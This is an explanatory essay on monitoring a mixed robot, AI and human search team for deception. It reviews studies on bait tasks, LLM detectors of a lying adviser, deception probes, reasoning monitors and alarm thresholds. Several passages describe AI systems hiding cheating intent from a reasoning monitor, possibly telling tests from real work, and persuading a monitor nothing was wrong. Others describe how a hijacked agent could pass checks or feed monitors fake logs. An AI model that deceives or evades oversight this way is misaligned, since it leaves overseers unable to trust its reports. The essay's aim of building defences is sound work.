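A bait task looks ordinary but has an answer that the monitor already knows. Unlike cross-checking, which needs a second source for each report, it needs one only beforehand, to establish that answer. Suppose the drone has photographed a red bag under the window of room 3. The operator sends R1 to search room 3 and doesn't mention the bag. If R1's report and images leave out the bag, R1 either searched badly or isn't reporting truthfully.

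In December 2025, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, built such tasks into a simulated surveillance team of ground robots, an AI that classifies their images and a human analyst. The robots have to photograph planted objects, the AI receives made-up detections, and the analyst receives images that somebody has already verified. The command centre gives each member a trust score:

trust = (matches + 10) / (tasks + 10) × exp(−0.001*t*),

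where "matches" counts the tasks on which the member's result agreed with the others', and *t* is the time since the last reset. If the score falls below 0.3, the member gets a bait task. Passing resets its trust to 1. Failing leads to a repair, which means reinstalling the robot's software, retraining the AI or replacing the analyst.

With these settings, the first bait task can come very late. Without the decay over time, a new member must fail 24 tasks in a row to trigger one (10/34 is 0.294), and a member with 40 successes must fail 117 in a row (50/167 is 0.299). If *t* rises by one per task, as in the paper's supplement, the decay shortens these runs only to 23 and 96.

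A robot that lies only occasionally can keep lying for much longer. If R1's reports are false for one room in five and match the others' for the rest, its score falls below 0.3 after about 980 tasks, or 245 searches of four rooms each, mostly because of the decay. A robot that never lies would get its first bait task after about 1,200 tasks, so the score hardly distinguishes the two.

Giving R1 bait tasks at random times would be better than waiting for trust to fall. If R1 lies about one room in five and can't recognise a bait task, five bait tasks have a 67% chance of exposing at least one lie, and ten have an 89% chance. But an honest robot that makes a mistake in one room in 20 has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten, so a single failure should lead to a closer look at R1 before anyone concludes that it lied.

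The simulation by Wan and colleagues uses assumed, not measured, attack success rates of 30% against a robot, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. The paper also gives three different success rates for missions with DASH under the heaviest attack: about 80% in the abstract, about 70% in the results section, and about 60% in the list of contributions and the conclusion. An undefended team succeeded less than 10% of the time, so DASH's advantage is large whichever figure is right.

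The best evidence for the bait tasks themselves comes from comparing DASH with a version that skips them and starts repairs as soon as trust falls below 0.3. At a moderate attack rate and with the most vulnerable members, DASH completed more than 80% of missions and the other version about 60%. However, about 65% of DASH's robots were still compromised. A surveillance team may get by if other members correct the errors, but a rescuer who acts on one false report may not. The simulated team also had five spare robots during repairs, while the search team has none. Wan and colleagues leave trials with physical robots and human operators to future work.

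A robot that lies only about one important room, or one that can tell bait from real work, would probably pass every bait task and so be fully trusted in DASH. The second case is a realistic concern with advanced models, since Claude Mythos 5 reasoned at length about whether its surroundings were real.

### A language model that reads the team's record

A language model could look for deception in the record of a team's ordinary work, without special tasks. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, March 2026) tested this on data from the "Learning to Lie" trivia experiment, in which an AI adviser was honest for ten rounds and then lied strategically. The models received the players' chat, everyone's choices and how the players divided their points, but not the trivia questions. They had to decide whether the adviser was helpful or malicious.

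| Rounds shown | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51% accuracy |
| 5 | o3 | 82% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, tuned | 83% accuracy |
| 1 | All untuned models | Called every round harmless |
| 1 | GPT-4.1-mini, tuned | Caught every malicious round, with false alarms on 17.8% of harmless ones |

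Guessing would score 50% in the five-round and ten-round tests, so GPT-4o did no better than chance. The ten-round test had only 50 samples, so o3's true accuracy there could plausibly be from 69% to 90%.

The untuned models' failure on single rounds is understandable, since an honest adviser also gives wrong answers. Musaffar and colleagues see it as part of a wider bias towards assuming good intentions, which was stronger in smaller models and when there was less evidence. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 50 labelled rounds removed the bias but made the model too suspicious. Its false alarm rate was 17.8% per round, so false alarms would accumulate quickly over a game. The researchers therefore judged the adviser malicious only after the number of flagged rounds passed a threshold. This method was about 78% accurate at best.

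More information did not always help the models. When the researchers withheld the difficulty of the questions and the division of points, o3 got worse but the other models improved, and GPT-4o rose above chance. A team that tries this should test which parts of its log help the model.

The paper contradicts itself on whether the models saw the correct answers. It describes the answers as part of each record, then says that the researchers deliberately withheld them, but the prompt in its appendix lists the correct option. The honest adviser was wrong about a quarter of the time and the dishonest one attacked in 260 of its 375 rounds, so with the answers visible, counting mistakes over ten rounds should separate the two fairly well. However, Musaffar and colleagues report that simple rules don't easily identify the behaviour. If the models did see the answers, the 82% result is weak evidence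 about performance in a search, where nobody tells the monitor afterwards which reports were true.

All the models in the test are now old, and newer ones may do much better. A new test should state clearly what information the model is given and include honest advisers that unintentionally become less accurate. Otherwise, it can't show whether the model recognises deception or only a drop in quality.

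A deceiver that lies no more often than an honest robot makes mistakes would probably go undetected. Musaffar and colleagues also warn that their method has not been proven to protect against an adversary that adapts to the detector. They suggest using it to flag behaviour for review by a person or a more detailed audit.

### Signals inside the machine

If a language model controls R1, a monitor may be able to examine how the model arrived at a report. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers train it on examples of honest and dishonest answers. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B in settings where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of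 ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

The false alarm rate is far lower than the tuned GPT-4.1-mini's 17.8%, but the researchers still consider such probes too weak to be a robust defence. The results come from one model's written answers, and a robot's movements and camera images may produce different patterns. SAFE already uses the internal activity of models that control robots, but to detect failing tasks rather than lies.

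A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, used one language model to check another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and about 60% when it had only the actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid reasoning that would be flagged, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. A developer who wants to use written reasoning as a check therefore shouldn't also use it as a training target.

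Even without such training, written reasoning can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The 2026 incident with Mythos 5 shows a different risk, because the monitor could see the reasoning and was persuaded by it that nothing was wrong.

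A probe would miss a machine's deception if the internal activity behind it differs from the examples in the probe's training data, and a reasoning monitor would miss it if the machine doesn't write its intention down. Both checks can also miss a hijacked R1, because its model may be honestly reporting position data that an attacker has falsified. An attacker who controls the whole computer can also send the monitor made-up reasoning or internal readings. These signals are useful only if they come from hardware that the attacker can't alter, so the camera at the side door is still necessary.

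### People and AI judging together

If people and AI miss different lies, a team could catch more by combining their judgements. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions included three sets on detecting deception. For each question, a program chose between the person's answer and the model's based on their stated confidence. In some versions, people first saw the model's two most likely answers, or worked on smaller questions the model had prepared.

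| Test set | People, by majority vote | GPT-5-mini | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda (60 questions) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| SHADE-Arena (64 questions) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (60 questions) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| All eight sets (952 questions) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The combinations barely improved on the model. The best one beat it by one question on Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies, but did worse by one question on SHADE-Arena. The overall gain of 0.4 percentage points is too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

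People and the model made different mistakes on deception. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, while the model noticed technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model found sabotage hidden in routine operations. The program couldn't use this difference because the model was no more confident on these questions when it was right than when it was wrong.

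Another problem was that showing people the model's suggestions helped them mainly when the model was right. On questions where the model was unsure, the suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Splitting the task into smaller questions worked worst of all. On the 17 deception questions where the model was unsure, the majority vote of people who worked on the smaller questions was never right, while the model alone got 14 right. The model's smaller questions were about the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

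The participants weren't experts, and the study used only one model, so trained operators with a stronger model might do better. The results still suggest dividing the work by type of evidence rather than by how confident the software is. The software can check positions, timings and routine commands while the operator reads R1's messages for odd requests or attempts to hurry her.

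## Judging whether a human teammate is deceiving

The operator who checks R1's messages for signs of manipulation could be deceiving the team herself. Suppose the building's owner has paid her to keep searchers out of the store she closed to robots. She marks it "searched and clear", and the rescuer walks past it. Monitoring software could check her work, or it could look for signs of the lie in her face and voice, as robotics researchers have mostly tried to do.

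### Reading faces, eyes and voices

Wagner, who had built robots that mislead people, also worked on one meant to detect when people misled it. In *Your Robot is Watching*, Surendran and Wagner had ten people play a bluffing game. The player put a card face down and named its suit, truthfully or not, and the opponent said whether they believed the claim. Each person played a computer, a human and a robot for seven minutes each, for 466 rounds in total. All three opponents guessed at random so their skill wouldn't affect how people played.

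The prediction program assumed that each player had a habitual sequence of visible cues when lying, such as a glance to the left followed by a hand on the head. After each round, it was told whether the player had lied, and it counted how often each sequence had accompanied a lie. In simulations with artificial players who each had one fixed sequence for lying, its predictions were correct about 95% of the time. When the artificial player switched to a new sequence halfway through a 50-round game, the program found the new one in only two games out of ten.

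Real people were much harder to read. The robot's software recognised just five gestures and couldn't separate them when they ran together, so two human coders watched the videos and noted 12 kinds of cue, including smiles, lip movements and glances. Their notes overlapped by only 41% on average. With these notes, the program was right 53% of the time. The coders also guessed who was lying, learning the truth after each round, and were right equally often.

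A coin toss would often do as well over 466 rounds. The program did slightly better than the coders when people faced the robot (58% against 53%), but that comparison covers only about 120 rounds. Surendran and Wagner don't report how often people lied, so always guessing the more common of lying and telling the truth might have been more accurate than both.

The coders' score is typical. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, which combined results from more than 24,000 judges, found that people distinguished lies from truths with about 54% accuracy. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truthful statements.

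A robot interviewer did better with measurements that people can't easily make. In *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues, 2019), participants watched two videos of robberies. They answered questions truthfully about one and lied about the other to protect a relative, and their pay depended on how well they kept to the role. A humanoid robot and a human each asked half of the questions. Participants took longer to answer and had wider pupils when they lied, whichever interviewer they faced. A program learned to classify answers from these signs, eye movements and how long the person spoke.

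The program was right 69% of the time on people it hadn't trained on. It caught 82% of lies but also flagged 44% of truthful answers as lies, partly because the researchers had tuned it to miss as few lies as possible. The test used 200 answers, 40 per participant, so it covered only five people. The robot also relied on eye-tracking glasses worn by the participants and on a researcher who timed their speech by hand. *Deception detection with machine learning* lists a later gaze-based robot study with a very similar score.

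*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, combined results from 3,653 classifiers of written or transcribed statements, without facial or vocal data. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Methods in which trained people score a statement's content reach about 70%, so Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75% that better software hasn't raised. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models. However, the literature search ended in March 2025, and most of the language models were prompted without being trained on the task, so newer or specially trained models may do better.

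| Who or what judged | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truthful statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without aids (Bond and DePaulo) | 54% | 47% | 39% |
| Program using visible cues (Surendran and Wagner) | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Robot interviewer, new people (Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues) | 69% | 82% | 44% |
| Same program, data from an earlier pilot study | 63% | 68% | 42% |
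| Same method, people it had trained on | 73% | 71% | 24% |
| Text classifiers, average (Loconte and colleagues) | 74% | Not reported | Not reported |

The tests differ too much to rank strictly, but none comes close to the accuracy a team would need before accusing somebody. Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues cite 65% accuracy for experienced police officers, but Loconte and colleagues note that professionals often do no better than chance, even when they are confident in their judgement.

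### From laboratory lies to a working team

These figures would probably be worse in a search team. Laboratory participants lie because a researcher has told them to, and they risk a few euros at most. In the robbery experiment, participants told all their lies in one session, whereas a bribed operator would hide one lie among many true reports. Higher stakes might make liars easier to spot, as Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues suggest, but would also make honest people more nervous when questioned, so it isn't clear that detection would improve.

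The signs have many innocent causes. *Truth and lies in your eyes* reports that pupils respond to light, effort, interest, surprise and uncertainty, and widen under stress and pain. A rescuer crawling through a dark building with a sprained wrist will experience most of these at once. If R2 asks her whether room 4 is safe, she may also answer slowly because she is listening for a falling ceiling.

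Deception detection is less reliable when the people or the setting change. The robot interviewer's accuracy fell from 69% to 63% on the pilot study's data, and all participants in the main experiment were Italian speakers. In the review by Loconte and colleagues, 82% of reports used English data and 42% concerned fake reviews. Testing a classifier on a new dataset lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points on average. But some classifiers did no better than chance when the type of lie changed, for example from false opinions to false intentions, and cues that worked in one language did not always work in another.

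It is also unclear what the classifiers learned to recognise. Only 12% of the reports used fully verifiable statements. In others, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and assumed they had complied, or inferred lies from signs such as a court's verdict. Estimated accuracy was 62% on data from in-person experiments, which are closest to a team's conversations, and 81% on data from online experiments. The in-person estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 45% to 76%.

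Even the best of these results would be nearly useless when lies are rare. Suppose the rescuer gives 100 answers and one is a lie. At the robot interviewer's rates for new people, the program would flag about 44 answers, and on average fewer than one would be the lie. Text classifiers have the same weakness. When 90% of statements are of one kind, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of about 84%, which is worse than the 90% from always choosing the more common kind.

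### Checking the work

The team can avoid most of these problems by checking what the operator reports instead of how she behaves. They can check a map entry the same way whether she looks calm or nervous, and whether she reports in Italian or English.

Bait tasks work for people as well as robots. On a long mission, the operator may review hundreds of drone images, and the team can mix in some that two other people have already checked. The team can then use her answers on those images to measure how often she misses a casualty. If she lies about only one place, the team can catch her this way only if some of the checked images show that place.

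Real images can be checked by a second person who reads them without seeing the operator's answers. If each reader misses one casualty in 20 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss one casualty in 400. The true rate will be higher because a dark or blurred image can cause both readers to miss the same casualty. If time is limited, the second reader should check every image that the rescuer will act on and a random sample of the rest.

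Access records show whether someone did the work behind a report. If the console log shows that the operator marked the store clear without opening its image, her report had no basis. But the log identifies only the account, so somebody else may have used her login.

None of these checks reveals motive. A tired operator and a bribed one can both mark an image as clear when it shows a casualty. Similarly, a teammate who takes an unexpected route may have an old map or have forgotten an order. DASH replaces any analyst who fails a bait task, so it would remove an exhausted analyst as well as a bribed one.

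The pattern of mistakes can help explain them. Suppose the operator wrongly clears four images out of 40, and all four are among the five that show the store. If her mistakes fell at random, the chance of this would be about one in 18,000. But the store may be darker than the other rooms, which could make its images harder to read. That explanation is less likely if a second reader gets those images right, and distraction is less likely if a log shows no radio calls at the time. The team would then have good reason to investigate, but someone would still have to find the payment or hear her explanation before calling it deception.

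The team can have the store searched again as soon as the two readings disagree, so the rescuer's safety doesn't depend on establishing the motive.

### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "workplace" broadly, including temporary sites and volunteers, so the term would cover a damaged building where unpaid rescuers are working. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, gait, typing rhythm, eye movements and heartbeats.

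The guidelines list lie detectors as one use of emotion recognition. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes identifying a person's intentions, and the Commission reads the workplace ban as covering intentions too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* questions this reading, because the ban itself mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority agrees with the Commission. The guidelines aren't binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so a court could decide otherwise.

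The dispute matters more for some lie detectors than others. On either reading, the ban covers a program that infers anxiety from the operator's voice and treats it as a sign of lying, because anxiety is an emotion. The robot interviewer's program infers lying directly from pupils and pauses, on the theory that lying takes mental effort. Its developer could argue that it infers no emotion, but relying on that argument would be risky.

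The safety exception probably wouldn't help. The European Commission limits it to protecting life and health, and excludes protection against theft or fraud. A search team might meet that condition because a false "clear" can lead to a death, but the employer must also show that the system is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. Both would be hard to show when a second reading is available and the detector flags 44% of truthful answers.

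| What the team wants to infer | Evidence | Position under the workplace ban |
|---|---|---|
| The rescuer is exhausted or in pain | Movement, eye closure | Outside the ban, because these are physical states |
| The rescuer is dangerously stressed while cutting through a beam | Voice, heart rate | Possibly allowed for safety, but the employer can't use the data to judge her performance |
| The operator is lying | Face, voice, pupils | Banned on the Commission's reading |
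| The operator's written report is false | Its wording | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |
| The operator never opened the image | Console log | Outside the ban |

Uses outside the ban can still face other rules. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, which could include software that scores bait tasks. Data protection law also applies. In 2022, the Hungarian authority found that Budapest Bank had broken that law by using AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and ordered the bank to stop.

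Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally high-risk rather than banned. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture". A robot that used a survivor's voice to judge whether he was angry could come under the same rules.

The workplace ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so some human-robot teams are exempt from all of these rules.

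### Whether dangerous work justifies monitoring

The case for monitoring people is strongest when the danger is immediate and the sign is physical. If the rescuer has stopped moving or is close to collapse, R2 can send help, and a false alarm wastes one radio call. Records of work can also protect honest people. If an attacker falsifies the map, the console log may show that the operator didn't do it.

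Judging honesty from the body is much harder to justify. It requires intimate data, since the same pupil and heart readings may reveal illness or fear. It may also be unfair, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and someone whose normal manner resembles what the program classifies as lying will be suspected repeatedly. Workers can seldom freely refuse their employer's request, and this imbalance of power is one of the main reasons for the European ban.

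Monitoring can also harm the work it is meant to protect. The European Commission warns that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work. A rescuer stressed by the detector would show more of the signs it treats as evidence of lying. She might also stop reporting uncertain observations, such as a faint sound that could be a voice, if hesitation counts against her.

Bait tasks and second readings can cause resentment too, especially if people discover them by accident. The team should tell everyone in advance about these checks and what happens after a failed one, without revealing which images are tests. Checking supervisors' work in the same way would be fairer and would also cover people whom an outsider has good reason to bribe.

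## Setting alarm thresholds, responding and testing the monitor

Bait tasks, second readings and position checks will sometimes flag honest teammates, who far outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose a teammate deceives the team in one mission in 1,000, and a check catches 90% of deceptive missions but also flags 5% of honest ones. Over 10,000 missions, the check will raise about 9 true alarms and 500 false ones, a precision of 1.8%.

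### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects intruders in computer systems. A survey of security alerts, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), shows that the problem persists. It cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

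Adding checks helps a great deal if their errors are independent. The figures below assume checks of the same quality and count a mission as flagged only if every check flags it.

| Checks that must agree | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Deceptive missions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 90% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 25 | 24% | 81% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 85% | 73% |

Using three checks instead of one raises the share of deceptive missions missed from 10% to 27%. It adds little work, because the team needs another check only on missions it has already flagged.

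Precision also depends on the assumed rate of deception. If a manufacturer announces a flaw that lets outsiders take over R1's model, the team might raise its estimate from one mission in 1,000 to one in 20. A single alarm from the same check would then have a precision of 49%.

A monitor's precision also depends on the kind of harmless behaviour it meets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested programs that look for hijacked software agents in records of the agents' actions. One program scored a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary, but 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from an attack. For R1, the hard cases are detours round rubble and trips to the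 charger, so a monitor tested only in clear corridors will seem more precise than it is.

### Checks that share R1's log

Two programs that both read R1's position log will often raise the same false alarms. If R1's clock runs slow, both may flag an honest robot. Suppose half of one program's false alarms come from clock errors that also trigger the other. Requiring both programs to agree then leaves about 260 false alarms in 10,000 missions instead of 25, and precision is 3% instead of 24%. Even if they share only one false alarm in ten, precision is about 10%.

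Programs that read the same log will also miss the same false entries. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during its attack. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* explains that the loop fed both the control room screens and any alarm software, so both showed a normal plant. An attacker who controls R1's log could do the same to any number of programs that read it, but a camera at the side door doesn't depend on that log.

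Using different AI models as judges gives less independence than it seems. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), language models judged their teammates, and some teammates were hard for every model to judge. That shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models erred independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work on software in which combining models improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. It also warns that models from different companies may share training data or a common base.

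The team can measure how often two checks raise false alarms together by running them on recordings of honest missions. If each check flags 5% of the missions and the checks are independent, both should flag about one mission in 400. Ten joint alarms in 400 missions would show that the alarms share a cause, which the team should find before it counts the checks as separate evidence.

### How false alarms accumulate

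A monitor that judges a teammate repeatedly has more chances to be wrong. The tuned language model that Musaffar and colleagues used to look for a lying adviser wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless rounds. If the team accuses an agent after a fixed number of flags, and errors in different rounds are independent, the team becomes more likely to accuse a harmless agent as the number of rounds grows.

| Rule | Honest agent accused within 10 rounds | Honest agent accused within 25 rounds |
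|---|---|---|
| Accuse at the third flag | 26% | 85% |
| Accuse at the fourth flag | 9% | 67% |

The researchers found that a threshold of three worked best over their 25-round games. They write that the rule accuses an agent when the count "exceeds" the threshold, which would mean four flags. Whether it takes three flags or four, the rule would accuse every honest agent that worked for long enough.

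A fairer rule requires more flags as time passes. Assume that a deceptive agent would get a flag in 60% of rounds. The monitor starts a score at 1 and multiplies it after each round by

probability of this result if the agent is deceptive ÷ its probability if the agent is honest.

A flag therefore multiplies the score by 0.6/0.178, or 3.37, and a round without one multiplies it by 0.4/0.822, or 0.49. For an honest agent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee that if the alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. An alarm level of 20 limits that chance to 5%.

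Taking logarithms turns this into a threshold on the number of flags. The alarm goes off when that number is at least 1.55 + 0.37 × the number of rounds.

| Rounds so far | Average flags for an honest agent | Flags needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 21 |

An agent that is deceptive from the start would set off this alarm after about eight rounds on average. One that turns deceptive later would take longer to detect, because its honest rounds would already have lowered its score. In the trivia game, the adviser was honest for ten rounds, after which the alarm would take about 17 more rounds to go off, but only 15 remained.

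The monitor can avoid this by starting a new score every five rounds, each with an alarm level of 100. Five scores cover 25 rounds with a total false alarm chance of at most 5%, and the score that starts at round 11 would detect the adviser after about 12 rounds. The cumulative-sum test used for plan changes also discards old evidence, but it raises false alarms at a steady rate for as long as it runs.

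*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) found that, in medical trials, a rule with this guarantee detects fewer real effects than a conventional rule when the data are checked only a few times. With five scheduled checks, it detected a real effect 69% of the time, compared with 87% for the conventional rule. When both rules checked after every pair of patients, it detected the effect 75% of the time, compared with 10% for the conventional rule. A monitor that checks R1 every few seconds should therefore use the growing requirement, while someone who reviews the logs at a few set times would do better with a conventional test.

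The guarantee also depends on honest rounds producing flags no more often than the monitor assumes, whatever happened before. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed recorded streams of real data through detectors designed to limit false alarms over time, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. In the original system, the automatic response to alarms caused the damage. The paper recommends reporting the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee.

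One reason to count those alarms is that errors can cluster. If dust causes one false flag against R1, it will probably cause the next one too, so a rule that counts flags may produce more false accusations against an honest robot than calculated.

A monitor with a low false alarm rate per step can still have a high rate per run. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe meant to predict when one AI agent is about to give a secret to another. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model, stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most harmless runs.

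The safest approach is to set the threshold on whole runs, using the highest score from each honest run, as with the conformal thresholds for exceptions. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for software agents whose runs vary in length. The method needs at least 29 successful runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a false alarm rate of at most 10% per run.

### Setting thresholds from costs

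The team shouldn't use one threshold for every response. Sending the drone to look at a room costs much less than shutting R1 down, so it needs much less evidence. If *p* is the probability that R1 is deceptive, *L* the loss that a response would prevent in that case, and *F* its cost if R1 is honest, the response is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*).

Suppose sending the rescuer into an unsafe room costs 500 points, and any of the responses below would prevent it.

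| Response | Cost if R1 is honest | Probability needed | After one alarm (1.8%) | After two independent alarms (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rescuer and recheck the room | 1 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Stop relying on R1's reports | 5 | 1.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Isolate R1 and end its search | 100 | 17% | No | Yes |

An alarm that is false 98% of the time is therefore still useful if the response causes little disruption. The table also shows why the programs' false alarms should be independent. When two programs that share half their false alarms both raise an alarm, the probability that it is real rises only to 3%, which isn't enough to justify isolating R1.

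Delay needs a cost as well. For each threshold, the team can estimate the average cost per search by adding

- missed events × the cost of a miss
- false alarms × the cost of a false alarm
- seconds of delay × the cost of a second.

For unannounced plan changes, raising the cumulative-sum alarm level from 4 to 6 cut the share of searches with a false alarm from about 30% to 5% but added 21 seconds of delay. If R1 changes its plan unannounced in one search in ten, the higher level adds an average of 2.1 seconds of delay per search and prevents a false alarm in about one search in four. The higher level is therefore better if a false alarm is worse than 8.4 seconds of delay, which it probably is if the operator needs half a minute to deal with each one. But if the rescuer is already moving based on R1's reports, a second of delay might matter ten times as much as a second of the operator's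 time, and the lower level would be better.

A threshold based on these estimates may produce more alarms than anybody can answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. Its detector flagged 63% of failed runs and 10% of good ones. At least 97% of its alarms were correct in the test data, where 87% of runs had failed, but only 25% would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. If there are more justified alarms than the operator can handle, software should carry out the simple responses, such as sending the drone for another look, and interrupt her only if the result still doesn't fit.

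*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on how long to wait before acting on a detector's signals, because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

### What false alarms do to people

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore or silence true ones. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites research in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many true alarms they missed.

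The sinking of the fishing boat *Louisa* off Scotland in 2016 shows how serious the consequences of disabling an alarm can be. The hold flooded while the crew slept, and three people died. The flood alarm didn't wake them because somebody had earlier disabled its sounder in their cabin, according to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's report *Sinking of vivier creel boat Louisa with loss of 3 lives* (2017). *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* attributes the disabling to repeated false alarms that had woken the crew. The liferaft also failed to inflate.

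The effect varies by setting. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that drivers ignored warning sounds in both the more reliable and less reliable conditions. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates, and one in which false alarms helped because drivers depended less on the system and coped better when it missed something. The team therefore can't predict the operator's reaction from the false alarm rate alone and has to observe her in realistic searches.

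She is more likely to keep checking alarms if checking is quick. An alarm about R1 should open the drone's image beside R1's reported position and show how often alarms of that kind have been real. If she mutes a type of alarm, the console should show that it is muted and turn it back on at the start of the next search.

### A response ladder for R1

The team should agree on its responses before the search, because the operator won't have time to design them when R1 goes through the side door. Whatever the cause, her first action should protect the rescuer. She should use a channel that R1 can't read to tell the rescuer not to enter any room that only R1 has checked. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) also tell organisations to prepare separate communication channels, and to develop and test their containment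 plans in advance.

The operator can then move up the following ladder as the evidence gets stronger.

| Step | What it means for R1 | Suitable if the cause is unknown? | Would it warn a deceiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | Have the drone pass the side door | Yes | Not if the pass looks routine |
| Ask | Request R1's position and its next room image | Yes | A routine request wouldn't, but "Why did you leave the corridor?" would |
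| Verify independently | Take a radio bearing and photograph a room R1 reported as clear | Yes | Not if R1 can't see who is checking |
| Limit permissions | Keep R1's new reports out of the shared map | Yes | Only if R1 can see the restriction |
| Move to a safe state | Send R1 to a checked spot and hold it there | Yes, if it may be in danger or dangerous | Yes |
| Isolate | Cut R1's network access and cancel its passwords and keys | Only with strong evidence, since an honest robot would lose help | Yes |
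| Investigate | Copy its memory and logs and look for a fault or takeover | Yes, once people are safe | Possibly, if R1 is still running |

The operator should ask early about most departures, because honest plan changes and blinded sensors are far more common than deception. But if the drone has already shown that R1's reported position is false, she should check some of R1's other reports before she asks R1 about the discrepancy. For example, she can make a routine request for an image and compare it with the drone's.

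Limiting R1's permissions is often the best step while the cause is unclear. R1 can keep searching and sending reports, but these go to a separate copy of the map that nobody uses for safety decisions. If R1 turns out to be honest, the team can check the reports and add them to the main map. The team has to enforce the restriction on its own computers, since a hijacked R1 might not obey a command to limit itself.

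A joint advisory by security agencies from five countries, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), recommends collecting logs and data first, then responding without alerting the intruder. According to the officials, quoted by TechTarget, hasty action can alter short-lived data and lead the intruder to hide their tracks or do more damage.

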